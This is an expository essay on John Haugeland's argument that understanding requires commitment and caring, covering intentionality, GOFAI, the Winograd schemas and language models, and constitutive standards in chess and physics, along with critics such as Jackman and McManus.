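# Existential Commitment and "Giving a Damn" as Conditions for Genuine Understanding

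## What question was Haugeland trying to answer?

John Haugeland (1945–2010) was an American philosopher who wrote about the mind, artificial intelligence and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He argued that understanding takes commitment. He thought nobody can understand a thing, or even be right or wrong about it, without taking responsibility for the standards that separate getting it right from getting it wrong. He denied that computers understand anything because they take no such responsibility and, as he put it, "don't give a damn".

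According to UChicago News' *John Haugeland, scholar and former philosophy department chair, 1945-2010* (2010), Haugeland took his first degree in physics at Harvey Mudd College in 1966 and his doctorate in philosophy at Berkeley ten years later. He taught at the University of Pittsburgh from 1974 and moved to the University of Chicago in 1999. One of his mentors at Berkeley was Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on his close reading of Heidegger to attack the artificial intelligence of the day. Haugeland stayed interested in both Heidegger and artificial intelligence. Pedersen, in his review of *Giving a Damn*, a 2017 volume of essays on Haugeland, calls Heidegger the main inspiration for Haugeland's thought, though much of it concerns computers, chess and laboratory science.

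The main texts span more than thirty years. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), Haugeland argued that to understand a story, a reader has to care about who he or she is. *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) was his account of the field for a wider public. "Truth and Rule-Following", the long closing essay of his collection *Having Thought* (1998), is about how things in the world can show that we are wrong about them. "Authentic Intentionality" (2002) brings that work back to computers. It starts from the premise that thinking presupposes intentionality, the property of being about something, so if thinking is computation, computation presupposes it too. Haugeland had finished about two-thirds of a book on Heidegger when he died, and Joseph Rouse edited his Heidegger writings as *Dasein Disclosed* (2013).

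### Being about something

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain intentionality as aboutness. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming and has no special connection with intending to do things. A belief can have this property by being about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Aboutness is an odd relation because its object need not exist. A person can sit only on a chair that exists, but can believe in Poseidon or want a two-ton diamond. Aboutness also depends on how one describes the object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but a man can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Strangler will.

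Maps have intentionality too, and theirs is easy to explain. A map of a coast is about that coast because a cartographer drew it to show the coast and sailors use it that way. Without those people, it would be only ink on paper. Haugeland called this kind of intentionality derivative because something that already had intentionality conferred it. The cartographer's belief that the harbour lies north of the headland is also about something. If something else conferred intentionality on that belief, we would still have to explain where that other thing got its own. Original intentionality is intentionality that nothing else conferred.

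Haugeland explained why he drew the distinction in an interview, Haugeland and Pagondiotis's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). Philosophers had long assumed that only mental phenomena could have original intentionality. He wanted to state that assumption so that he could ask whether anyone could defend it and what the alternatives were. Without this explanation, one might think the distinction was meant to exclude machines.

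Daniel Dennett, Haugeland's co-author in 1987, thought that nobody has original intentionality. In a passage he wrote alone, Dennett describes an American vending machine that enters a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug triggers the same state, the machine has made a mistake, but only because its owners want quarters. Suppose the machine is then sent to Panama, where the quarter-balboa had the same weight, thickness and diameter, and its new owner installs it to take that coin. The state is physically the same as before, but now it is a mistake when an American quarter triggers it. Most people will readily agree that this machine has only derivative intentionality. Dennett claims the same is true of us: an item that a shopper remembers has exactly the status of an item on a written shopping list. He counted Haugeland as an ally on this point. That description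 fits the later Haugeland badly, since by 2002 he took it for granted that people have original intentionality and was trying to work out what it requires.

### Right and wrong

In the 2006 interview, Haugeland first asks the familiar question of how anything can be about anything. He then replaces it with one he says is ultimately equivalent, which is how there can be a difference between being right and being wrong about things, "a difference that depends on those things themselves." He makes the change because, if a belief or a map could not fail, it would be empty to say that it had succeeded or that it was about anything.

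The last part of the question matters most. Dennett's vending machine can be right or wrong about a coin, but its owner can reverse which is which by changing his mind about the coin he wants. The map is a better case. Once people have agreed that up is north and that a blue line is a river, whether the map is right depends on the river. So there must be both a standard, which people supply, and a fact that they do not control. Haugeland wanted to know how the two fit together, and what sort of creature could hold itself to such an arrangement.

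Haugeland uses science as his example. Scientists use refined experimental procedures to produce results, and their theoretical laws rule out some conceivable results, so the two can clash. He thought this risk gives the claims that survive it their authority, and that astrology lacks this authority because astrologers never run the risk. But a clash has an effect only on people it bothers. Someone who didn't care whether theory and observation agreed could not be a scientist. That seems right about science, but he offers it as a sketch of a special case, and it takes more argument to extend it from a physicist with an anomalous reading to a child following a bedtime story.

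### The machines he had in mind

In its first decades, artificial intelligence mostly meant programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) explains the idea using games. A formal system, such as peg solitaire, has tokens, a starting position and rules that fix the legal moves. In peg solitaire, nothing outside the board affects the game, each peg is definitely in a hole or definitely out of it, and a player can check any move in a finite number of steps. The game stays the same if the pegs are replaced with marbles, or with helicopters on a big enough board. A computer is an automatic formal system, meaning a device that makes the moves by itself.

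The tokens get their meaning from an interpretation. The rules of school algebra depend only on the shapes of the formulas, but they preserve truth, so anyone who starts from a true equation and follows them will end with a true equation. A machine can follow them too, and it will produce truths without using what the symbols mean. In Haugeland's words, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." Dennett called such a machine a semantic engine. The hypothesis behind the research programme was that people are semantic engines too.

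The symbols in such a machine don't simply mean whatever we choose. Haugeland imagines a device that prints apparent gibberish in fifteen arithmetical symbols. There are over a trillion ways to reassign those symbols among the usual digits and operations, and nearly all of them turn the printout into false equations or nonsense. Haugeland supplies one that makes all six sample lines true. A person who has it can use arithmetic to predict what the machine will print next, so it reflects a real connection between the symbols and the numbers. The test is much vaguer outside mathematics. A conversation has to make sense, which takes more than being true, and Haugeland knew of no satisfactory account of what making sense is.

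In his 1985 book, Haugeland called this programme "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI. It tried to produce intelligence by combining a large store of facts about the world with a flexible ability to reason from them. The name was already a little nostalgic, because by the mid-1980s many younger researchers were moving to connectionist systems, the predecessors of today's neural networks.

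Much of Haugeland's complaint about GOFAI was that it didn't work. He liked Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's 1960 example, "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing pen or a playpen, and a person decides at once, because boxes don't fit inside fountain pens. A program can store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it also needs a way to recognize that size is the relevant fact here. It might try every combination of stored facts, but there would soon be far too many to check. In chess, by Haugeland's estimate, looking five full moves ahead already involves a quadrillion possibilities, though a player who could narrow each choice to three sensible moves would have only 59,049 to consider. Context can also overturn the obvious answer. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen.

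Haugeland thought GOFAI researchers' second and deeper failure was to concentrate on language and treat seeing, handling and making things as mere input and output. In people these skills are bound up with language, and he doubted that either could be what it is without the other. He drew this lesson from how the programme had stalled, and did not claim to have proved that symbol manipulation must fail.

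### How he differed from Searle

John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is the most famous argument that computers do not understand, and Haugeland can seem to be making the same point. Searle imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for answering Chinese sentences. His answers are fluent, but he knows no Chinese. Since a computer also only follows instructions, Searle concludes that it understands no more than he does.

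In the interview, Haugeland says Searle is right that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but that this is beside the point. The man plays the part of the processor, and nobody had suggested that the processor would understand Chinese. The hope was that the whole system, which also includes the rules and a store of knowledge, would understand it.

Haugeland also differed from Searle about what kind of argument could succeed. *Semantic engines* separates two strategies. The "hollow shell" strategy grants that a machine might behave perfectly but insists that it would still lack some essential ingredient, much as someone might say that no drink made from coal tar would count as wine, whatever it tasted like. The "poor substitute" strategy denies that the machine will ever behave that well, just as someone might deny that coal tar can be made to taste like wine. Searle's argument is of the first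 kind, and in 1981 Haugeland thought the second much more likely to succeed. He considered caring as the missing ingredient and was unpersuaded. If a robot seemed disappointed, embarrassed and ambitious on the right occasions, he wrote, it would be very hard to insist that it was only unfeeling metal. He said much the same about original intentionality. A robot that acted on its opinions, defended them and changed them in the face of counter-evidence would seem to have opinions of its own.

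Twenty-five years later he was firmer. He told Pagondiotis that people can choose whether to follow a rule, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program. He anticipated the reply that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is just obeying a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile". He gives no argument for this verdict. Instead, he says that people can tell what they have been told to do from what they ought to do, and that they answer for the choice. He was "quite confident" that computational machines could not. This confidence is hard to reconcile with the 1981 essay, where a machine that behaved in all the right ways would have left the sceptic looking for some further criterion. Perhaps by 2006 he believed he had found one.

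### The claim to test

The long-standing opposing view to any such criterion is functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, describes functional theories of intentionality as the most popular. On these theories, a machine has genuine intentional states if its internal states play the right roles and have the right causal links to the world.

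Language models can now converse fluently, but they are not built the way GOFAI proposed. A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, software feeds it enormous quantities of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The software then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that came next more probable. Developers usually add a second round of training, in which people or automatic checks score the model's answers and the software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes in a rule about boxes and pens. To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit, other software runs it, and the result is added to the text from which the model produces its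 next step.

Bar-Hillel's sentence gives such systems little trouble, so the poor-substitute argument has lost much of the evidence Haugeland had for it. The argument about responsibility does not depend on that evidence. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025), published in *Continental Philosophy Review*, returns to the 1979 essay and restates this argument for language models, making care and the capacity for responsibility conditions of any understanding. In the mature version, as Kumar's review of *Giving a Damn* describes it, a person freely undertakes to persevere with a practice, on pain of having to give it up, and what the person says within it stays answerable to the world.

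Laid out as a chain, the argument has three links:

1. Understanding needs objectivity. To understand something is to be able to get it right or wrong, where the thing itself settles which.
2. Objectivity needs standards. A thing can show that a claim about it is wrong only if something already fixes what would count as a failure.
3. Standards need someone committed to them, who will not put up with violations and who answers for the result.

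If no computer can be that someone, then no computer understands.

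## Why did he say that computers "don't give a damn"?

The remark comes from the opening pages of "Understanding Natural Language", which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in November 1979. Haugeland spent most of the essay leading up to his reason for it.

Haugeland thought language was a good test of intelligence in general, because nobody can understand a text without understanding what it is about. According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's lecture notes on the essay, he counted a candidate as understanding a text if it could answer the questions that competent people could answer after reading it. He argued that this takes more than a dictionary and a grammar, because a reader has to fit each sentence into some larger whole. He called this dependence on a whole "holism" and described four kinds.

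### The chess player and the sceptic

Suppose someone claims that an unfamiliar device plays chess, and a sceptic doubts it. According to *Haugeland's understanding*, Haugeland required the person making the claim to say what counts as the device's inputs and outputs, and to supply a manual that translates the outputs into chess moves. The sceptic then plays against the device. If the same manual consistently translates the outputs into legal and reasonable moves, the sceptic has little left to object to.

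No single output could have settled the matter. A signal makes sense as a queen move only if the pieces were in a certain position, and they were in that position only because earlier signals were a knight move and a bishop move. Haugeland called this the holism of intentional interpretation, and it applies to people as well. In an example from Lancaster University, somebody lies down in the middle of the road. He may be tired, protesting against lorries, or convinced that he is a strip of asphalt. An observer can choose among these explanations only by assuming a lot about his other beliefs.

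The interpreter has to supply a scheme that makes sense of the whole performance. Machines in 1979 had little trouble producing a performance that could be interpreted this way, since chess programs already played legal and sensible games. Haugeland introduced this first holism mainly to distinguish it from the others.

### Raincoats, toreadors and the moon

In Haugeland's sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet," "it" could grammatically refer to the bathtub. Readers don't notice the ambiguity, because they know that people put wet coats where the drips will do no harm, and that a wet bathtub is no reason to put a coat in it. Another of his sentences describes a toreador whose blouse draped stylishly but whose pants "seemed painted on", and readers understand that the pants were tight.

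Understanding each sentence requires some piece of everyday knowledge, and nobody can tell in advance which. The raincoat's colour and its position in the tub don't matter, and a reader ignores both without having to consider them. Haugeland called this common-sense holism. He described it as happening in "real time" because any part of common sense may become relevant with each new sentence, whereas the rules of chess stay the same throughout the game. A 1979 program failed on the raincoat example for the same reason it failed on Bar-Hillel's box and pen.

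Haugeland illustrated the third kind, situation holism, with a story about Khoja, the wise fool of Turkish folk tales. One evening Khoja looks into a well and sees the moon, where it is no use to anybody. He throws in a hook on a rope, and the hook catches on a rock. He pulls until it comes loose and he lands on his back. He sees the moon in the sky again and is proud of himself.

The story never mentions a reflection. To follow it, a reader has to track both what happened (a hook came off a rock) and what Khoja thinks happened (he pulled the moon out of a well). His pride makes sense only given that belief. General knowledge of wells and hooks is not enough, because the situation may never have come up before. *Haugeland’s understanding* quotes Haugeland's observation that much of what makes sense to us concerns some "possibly unique" circumstance rather than a topic we have a word for.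 A program that filed its knowledge by topic might have had entries for wells and the moon but none for Khoja's situation.

Detective stories require the same of a reader for hundreds of pages. The author scatters ambiguous clues, and only the plot as a whole determines which words deserved attention. So the reader has to guess ahead, and reinterpret earlier conversations when a guess turns out wrong.

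### What machines have learned to do since

Researchers later built a test out of sentences much like the one about the raincoat. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts how the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd. He modeled it on a sentence from Winograd's 1972 thesis on language understanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated".

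A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun stands for. Levesque tried to rule out pairs that a program could solve by a simple trick. He excluded a pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. He also excluded one in which a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "racecar" and "fast" tend to occur together.

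The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to, offering two answers. The pairing defeats crude rules, such as always choosing the nearer noun. A program that follows this rule will be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other, so on average it scores 50 per cent, no better than guessing. People should score close to 100 per cent.

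In a 2016 competition, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first score above chance on the original collection was 57.1 per cent, in 2018. By November 2019, a language model with extra training had reached 90.1 per cent. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's developers, declared the test defeated in a 2023 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*.

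They did not conclude that the programs had common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that engineers would find ingenious ways to solve this one kind of puzzle without getting closer to understanding, and the paper grants that he was right. In 2013, several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested that a system should also have to explain its choices.

Chatbots now do that readily. In *Haugeland’s understanding*, the philosopher Joseph Lemelin asked ChatGPT about the raincoat. It answered that the coat was wet, because a wet bathtub would have no clear connection with the decision to leave the coat there. One reply is weak evidence, especially about a sentence that has been in print since 1979. Lemelin's own view is stronger evidence, because he is defending Haugeland and still thinks present models appear to satisfy all the conditions in the first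 three holisms. He also sees no sign of a limit in principle on what they can produce. If that is right, Haugeland's case against them has to rest entirely on the fourth holism.

### Caring about who one is

A friend of Haugeland's once kept a white rat that was tame enough to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she might have crushed it by moving. So she "very sheepishly" let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passersby applauded.

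Haugeland asked how a translator would put "sheepishly" into German. Some of the candidate words suggest that a person is simple or stupid, while others suggest that she is bashful. He claimed that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident being described was. Embarrassment is possible only for someone with a sense of self that matters to them and that an awkward moment can compromise.

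Lancaster University reports two more of his stories. In one, Ralph asks Lucifer how someone so brilliant and beautiful lost his place in heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and has Ralph keep praising him. After some hours, Ralph gets bored and suggests they take turns, and Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said. He is passing off a monstrous betrayal as a small slip. Readers see through the excuse because they have felt guilty about smaller things and been tempted to use it themselves.

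The other story is from Aesop. A farmer's son steps on a snake, which bites and kills him. The farmer cuts off the snake's tail, and the snake attacks his animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and suggests that they could be friends now that they are even. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. To understand the refusal, a reader has to see why nothing can make up for a dead son. The farmer's offer would be reasonable if both sides were only counting injuries.

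Haugeland concluded that guilt, folly, self-respect and achievement can matter only to a being that cares about who it is "as some sort of enduring whole", and that "only such a being can read." The word "enduring" matters because a man who feels guilty about something he did last year has to regard the person who did it as himself, and to mind what sort of person that makes him. Haugeland called this existential holism. The whole that a reader needs is now the reader's own life, rather than a set of rules, a stock of common sense or a plot.

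His reason for denying this to machines is very brief and seems to go as follows. Many things matter only because something else does, as an umbrella matters because staying dry matters, but eventually something has to matter for its own sake. Who one is plausibly matters in that way. Machines "(at present)" have no personality, so they have no stake in who they are, and "on these grounds" nothing can really matter to them.

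Haugeland himself qualified the claim in two ways in 1979. He left room for a later machine that had a personality, though he didn't explain how anyone would recognize one. He also described concern with who one is as "at least one" thing that matters for its own sake, so a machine might conceivably care about something else in that way. He was less confident then than in the 2006 interview, where he ruled out computational machines.

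### Is it enough to know about caring?

The doubtful step is from understanding embarrassment to being able to feel it. A translator has to know that people find it embarrassing to undress in public, but this is a fact about people, and it isn't obvious that someone has to be able to feel embarrassed to know it.

In the version of the argument in his 1985 book, Haugeland predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared what he called their "ego involvement". *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) objects that he had not shown that a system must simulate the processes behind ego involvement to understand such talk. It adds that even if simulation were necessary, a system could simulate ego involvement without having any.

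Haugeland could answer the first point by saying that people can embarrass themselves in endlessly many ways, so no list of facts will cover them all. A reader works out that the incident with the rat was embarrassing but not disgraceful by imagining being there. If that is the only way to tell, a system that can't be embarrassed will eventually pick the wrong German word.

But this prediction about performance now looks wrong. The Winograd collection already contained an item of this sort. Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the program has to work out who is "hurt" or who is "ungrateful". Lemelin goes further, saying that current models meet the interpretive challenges Haugeland set. They learn from a vast amount of writing by people who do get embarrassed, and that may be another way to reach the right answers, one Haugeland did not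 consider in 1979.

Examples of human readers don't settle much about whether understanding requires caring. Someone who has never been jealous can follow a play about jealousy, but that person has been proud, hurt and ashamed about other things, and Haugeland did not say that readers must have felt every emotion they read about. The decisive case would be a reader who cared about nothing and still answered every question about the play correctly. A language model might be that reader, but we would first have to know that it cares about nothing, and some functionalists would dispute that.

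Even if a computer cares about nothing, knowing that an incident is embarrassing is different from wincing at it. A man who has never found anything funny could still explain accurately why the rat story is funny. Most people would feel that he was missing something, but it is much harder to say that what he misses is part of the story's meaning, since he can paraphrase the story, translate it and predict who will laugh.

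By the standard Haugeland started from, this man has understood the story, because he can answer the questions. Anyone who denies this has to give up that standard, as Lemelin in effect does. Lemelin treats the first three holisms as aspects of time within a single structure of care. On his view, caring makes human reading a different capacity from the start, rather than adding something to skills that people and machines share, however similar the results look. That may be true, but Haugeland does not argue for it in the 1979 essay. Lemelin's view also turns Haugeland's complaint into a hollow-shell argument, the kind that Haugeland thought in 1981 was less likely to succeed.

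### Texts with nobody in them

Much writing involves no one who could be embarrassed, and Haugeland allowed for this by exempting a few "highly restricted domains", such as playing chess, making airline reservations and analysing mass spectra (the readings chemists use to identify a substance). Outside them, he thought, even the most ordinary conversations are "fraught with life and all its meanings", and understanding them is no different in kind from appreciating literature.

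He was probably right about conversation. Even a newspaper report of a chess match may say that the champion threw away a won game, and a reader with no idea of folly will miss the point. But a reader needs neither an idea of folly nor self-respect to understand a bare list of the moves or a proof in geometry. Readers understand the proof by seeing that each line follows from earlier ones.

These exemptions are hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere in the essay that existential holism is essential to understanding any text that has meaning "in a familiar sense". Perhaps he would have said that a list of moves has no meaning in that sense. In that case the essay shows, at most, that a machine can't understand writing about people. It gives no reason to think that a machine must give a damn about anything to understand a proof or a mass spectrum.

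To close that gap, Haugeland needed a kind of caring that is as necessary for understanding a proof or a chess position as it is for understanding a story. The obvious candidate is caring about getting things right, which at first seems to have little to do with embarrassment or guilt. He took up this kind of caring in his later work, using examples from chess and laboratory science, the sort of case he had set aside in 1979.

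## How can things in the world show that we are wrong about them?

People who want to get things right need a way to find out when they are wrong. Haugeland asked how that is possible in two essays in *Having Thought*, "Objective Perception" and "Truth and Rule-Following".

The first essay distinguishes recognizing something from responding to it. A supermarket door opens for a shopper and also for a loose trolley, but nobody thinks the door mistook the trolley for a shopper. *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* begins with the passage in which Haugeland draws this distinction. He says that a response could equally well be a response to any of several things. For the door, these might include a shopper, a moving object or a change in the light reaching a sensor. Someone who recognizes a thing recognizes something definite and can get it wrong. Haugeland thought these two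 features went together because the thing a person recognizes settles whether the recognition was correct.

It is surprisingly hard to explain how a thing could show that we are wrong about it. In *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, Henry Jackman discusses a man who says "deer" when he sees a deer and also when he sees a cow far away. We want to say that he is wrong about the cow. But if we know only what prompts him to use the word, we could just as well conclude that he means "deer or distant cow" and has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

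One answer is that he is wrong because other speakers would not call the animal a deer. Haugeland accepted that kind of answer for greetings and dance steps. If everyone in a town bows on meeting, bowing is how people greet each other there, and they can't all be mistaken about it. But a whole village could take distant cows for deer. Haugeland saw a "fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity that could not allow for everyone being consistently wrong about something.

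### What the rules of chess involve

Haugeland's own solution starts with games. The rules of chess are constitutive because without them there would be no chess to play. Table manners are not, since people would still eat without them. Haugeland thought that philosophers who talked about constitutive rules failed to distinguish four things.

Some rules of chess tell players what they may and must do. For example, players must move bishops diagonally and must get out of check. Haugeland called these rules constitutive regulations. But chess also depends on things that no player does. While the players think, a bishop must not drift to the next square or turn into a knight. Nobody could play chess with pieces that did this, but rule books have little reason to mention it because wooden pieces don't. Haugeland used the term constitutive standards for the requirements on everything that happens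 in the game, whether or not a player brings it about. These standards determine what a bishop is, so a salt cellar can be a bishop if the players move and capture it as one.

The players also have to be able to tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards, an ability Haugeland called a constitutive skill. The last of the four is the players' commitment to the standards. Without it, they could notice a violation and ignore it.

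Players also need more ordinary abilities, which Haugeland called mundane skills, such as telling a bishop from a pawn, seeing which square it is on, and picking it up and putting it down. A player uses a mundane skill to see that there is a bishop on d3, and a constitutive skill to tell whether it could legally have got there. The two kinds of skill depend on each other, because nobody can check a position without seeing what is in it, and there would be no bishops to see without the standards that make something a bishop.

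### The bishop on d3

Suppose a player takes the white bishop on d3 for the one that began the game on c1. A bishop moves only diagonally, so it always stays on squares of one colour. Since c1 is dark and d3 is light, the bishop from c1 cannot be on d3.

The player's observations do not contradict each other by themselves, since a piece of wood can be on a dark square at noon and on a light one an hour later. They conflict only when the player adds that no bishop can move from a dark square to a light one. In a sentence that Jackman quotes, Haugeland defines a test as a "confrontation" that requires at least two mundane skills and at least one constitutive skill. Here the player's mundane findings are that the piece is a bishop, that it started on c1 and that it is now on d3. The constitutive finding is that these can't all be true, but it does not identify which is false.

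The player has most likely misidentified the piece. White's other bishop starts on f1, a light square, and can reach d3 in one move once the pawn on e2 is out of the way. If it moved there, f1 should be empty, the score sheet should show the move, and the bishop from c1 should be on a dark square or among the captured pieces. Or the piece may be a pawn, or may be standing on d2. The player can check all of this by looking again.

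If none of these checks turns up a mistake, someone may have made an illegal move earlier. Perhaps a player slid the bishop carelessly or brushed it with a sleeve. For this explanation to be right, the bishop must have gone from a dark square to a light one, which no legal move allows. The explanation leaves the standard unchanged. Haugeland said that illegal moves are conceivable but not possible. Players can recognize an illegal move when they see it, but strictly speaking it is not a move in chess, so they put the piece back and carry on.

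The remaining explanation is that this isn't chess. The players may be using a variant in which bishops can step sideways, or a child may have been arranging the pieces. One stray bishop isn't enough to show this. Other pieces should also be turning up where chess does not allow them, and the people at the board should not mind. The player would also have to give up much more to accept this explanation, because if the game isn't chess, nobody is in check, nobody is winning, and the piece on d3 is not a chess bishop.

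Misidentification is usually the better explanation because so many other findings support it. The empty square, the score sheet, a second white bishop on g5 and the opponent's memory all fit together if the bishop on d3 came from f1. Haugeland says such findings "gang up on" the one that does not fit. They can do so only because the standards limit which findings can be true together. Likewise, when the man walks closer to the distant animal and sees a cow, he has a reason to withdraw his earlier report of a deer, because deer do not turn into cows. A whole village could make the same mistake and correct it in the same way.

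This works only if the standards rule out something that people could otherwise observe. If a bishop could get to any square by any route, no report of where it stood would conflict with a report of where it began. Haugeland used the term "excluded zone" for the cases that players could recognize but that the standards forbid. Such cases must be conceivable, but they must never occur. People must also be slow to abandon a standard or a skill. If they revised either at the first sign of trouble, Haugeland wrote, all testing would be "a farce".

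A machine can do much of this. A program with a camera above the board could identify the pieces, keep track of where each one started and flag a bishop on the wrong colour. To deny that it is playing chess, Haugeland has to appeal to the way people hold to a standard, which he called commitment.

### From the board to the laboratory

A two-kilogram trolley runs along a level track at three metres per second, hits a stationary one-kilogram trolley and sticks to it. Momentum is mass multiplied by velocity, and the total stays the same as long as nothing outside pushes on the trolleys. The total before the collision is 2 × 3 = 6. The joined trolleys have a mass of three kilograms, so they should move at two metres per second, but a student measures 2.5.

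Each of the student's readings, including a trolley's speed of 2.5 metres per second, is plausible on its own. But if they are all right, the total momentum rose from 6 to 7.5, which would violate conservation of momentum.

In *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of ‘Dasein’*, Denis McManus describes how Haugeland thought an honest scientist should respond when her results don't fit together. She first suspects her procedure and checks whether the scales are accurate, whether the timer started late and whether the track slopes. If she checks carefully and finds no fault, she has to doubt the laws that determine how the results should fit together. Haugeland thought that the basic laws of physics serve as constitutive standards, meaning that they define mass, force and momentum by specifying how these must be related.

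A student who gets a strange reading should blame the track, but physicists have sometimes had to decide whether to question their findings or give up a standard. In the 1920s they knew that the electrons leaving certain radioactive nuclei carried varying amounts of energy, although conservation of energy seemed to require a fixed amount. A measurement of the total heat in 1927 ruled out the possibility that the electrons were losing some of their energy on the way out. Niels Bohr was willing to give up strict conservation of energy. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an undetected particle was carrying off the missing energy, and experimenters detected it in 1956. Pauli kept the standard and concluded that the findings were incomplete, much as a chess player might conclude that he had overlooked a second bishop.

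Physicists have to find out whether any set of standards makes sense of what they observe. The people who made up chess only had to discover that their game could be played.

### Can one person keep a standard?

Some philosophers think Haugeland moved on from the community too quickly. On a view often associated with Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, standards of correctness exist only among people who can correct one another. A person on his own decides what his rule requires in each new case, so whatever seems right to him is right. A solitary chess player is supposed to notice that the bishop from c1 can't be on d3, but he might just as easily decide that his rule had always allowed an exception. With nobody else to object, it is hard to see what makes this decision a mistake.

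Haugeland could accept much of this. The scientists he describes follow their community's norms for doing experiments properly, and people normally learn chess from other people. But agreement on how bishops move does not settle where this bishop came from. Everyone in the tournament hall might think it came from c1, and they would all be wrong if it came from f1.

Defenders of the community can point out that a member of a group, unlike a solitary person, can be out of step with others. That explains how one member can be wrong, but Haugeland wanted to know how all of them could be. If a chess club made up an exception every time a position caused trouble, its members could agree on every exception and still be testing nothing. To test anything, they would have to refuse to make such exceptions, just as the solitary player would. People may well have to learn that refusal from others, but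 this would not make agreement the measure of whether they are right.

### Could the standards themselves be false?

Jackman agrees with Haugeland that recognition and standards have to work together, but objects that in Haugeland's account only mundane findings can be mistaken. A constitutive finding can show that mundane findings are incompatible with one another, but Haugeland says that mundane findings can never be incompatible with the constitutive finding. Haugeland also says that modifying a constitutive skill changes "the game itself". Jackman compares this to Henri Poincaré's view that the axioms of geometry define words such as "point" and "line", so nobody could discover that the axioms were false. Haugeland's standards begin to look like conventions, which can't be false even if they turn out to be unworkable.

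Haugeland's view that things must meet certain standards to count as what they are seems right for chess but wrong for cats. If people started moving bishops sideways, they would be playing a different game, not discovering something new about bishops. But Jackman borrows a case from Hilary Putnam in which all cats turn out to have always been robots. If being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland apparently has to say that there were never any cats. It is more natural to say that we were wrong about what cats are. Jackman makes a similar point about beliefs. Haugeland treated rationality as a standard that beliefs have to meet, but nearly everyone has some beliefs that contradict each other, and these are still beliefs.

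Haugeland said that people can revise their constitutive skills, and that making sense of objects "is not free". If what people find keeps failing to fit a set of standards, the whole set fails, however much they would like to keep it. So the choice of standards is not arbitrary, and the charge of conventionalism is too strong if it means that any standards would do.

But a false standard still differs from an unworkable one. If Bohr had been right, physicists would probably have said that energy was not always conserved and that their predecessors had been wrong about it. If conservation is part of what makes anything energy, Haugeland would have to say that those predecessors had not been talking about anything real. Jackman's description seems closer to what physicists would say. He makes the same point about followers of Aristotle's physics, whose standards eventually failed. It would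 be strange to conclude that they had been describing a fantasy when they watched a stone fall.

 

Haugeland's best defence is to count far fewer things as standards. Most of what we think we know about cats would then be ordinary belief, which we could find to be false. The standards would be more basic, such as those he discusses for ordinary things, which do not pop in and out of existence, change their properties at random or appear to only one observer. Robot cats would meet these standards, so we would still have been right that the cat was on the mat, even though we were wrong about what was inside it.

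Jackman doubts that even standards this basic are beyond correction. Einstein might have thought that physical objects could not act on each other at a distance, but a physicist could believe he had discovered that they do, and would still call them physical. Haugeland therefore needs a way to tell which beliefs are standards. The obvious test is whether people would give up the game before the belief, but its result is clear only in a crisis.

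This disagreement weakens Haugeland's argument about understanding less than it might seem to. Jackman wants an account in which people can correct both kinds of skill, but he agrees that they can't drop a general belief as soon as an observation conflicts with it. Otherwise, the man in the field could save his first report by deciding that deer sometimes turn into cows. So Jackman's account also requires people to hold some claims steady while they test others.

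### Does the account escape idealism?

Haugeland worried that his early work on Heidegger led to idealism, here meaning the view that what things are depends on how we understand them. According to Joseph Rouse's introduction to *Dasein Disclosed*, which McManus quotes, Haugeland feared that his reading gave things no authority over how people understood them, so that a whole way of understanding the world might "float free as mere fantasy". He tried to prevent this with his account of how experiments can discredit basic laws.

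McManus shares the aim but doubts that the account achieves it. Scientists rely on accepted physics even to read their instruments. Haugeland's example is the cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails. Someone who does not already accept a good deal of physics can learn nothing from the trails. If the trails then discredit that physics, they also undermine the reasons for reading them as the trails of particles. McManus asks whether the trails have then shown anything, and how they could lead anyone to a better theory. He also argues that if grasping certain facts takes particular skills, people with different skills will grasp different facts, rather than understand the same facts better or worse. Haugeland seems to have felt a related difficulty, since in a late essay he called it "a difficult and vexing problem" to say how the objects of Newton's physics are related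 to those of Einstein's.

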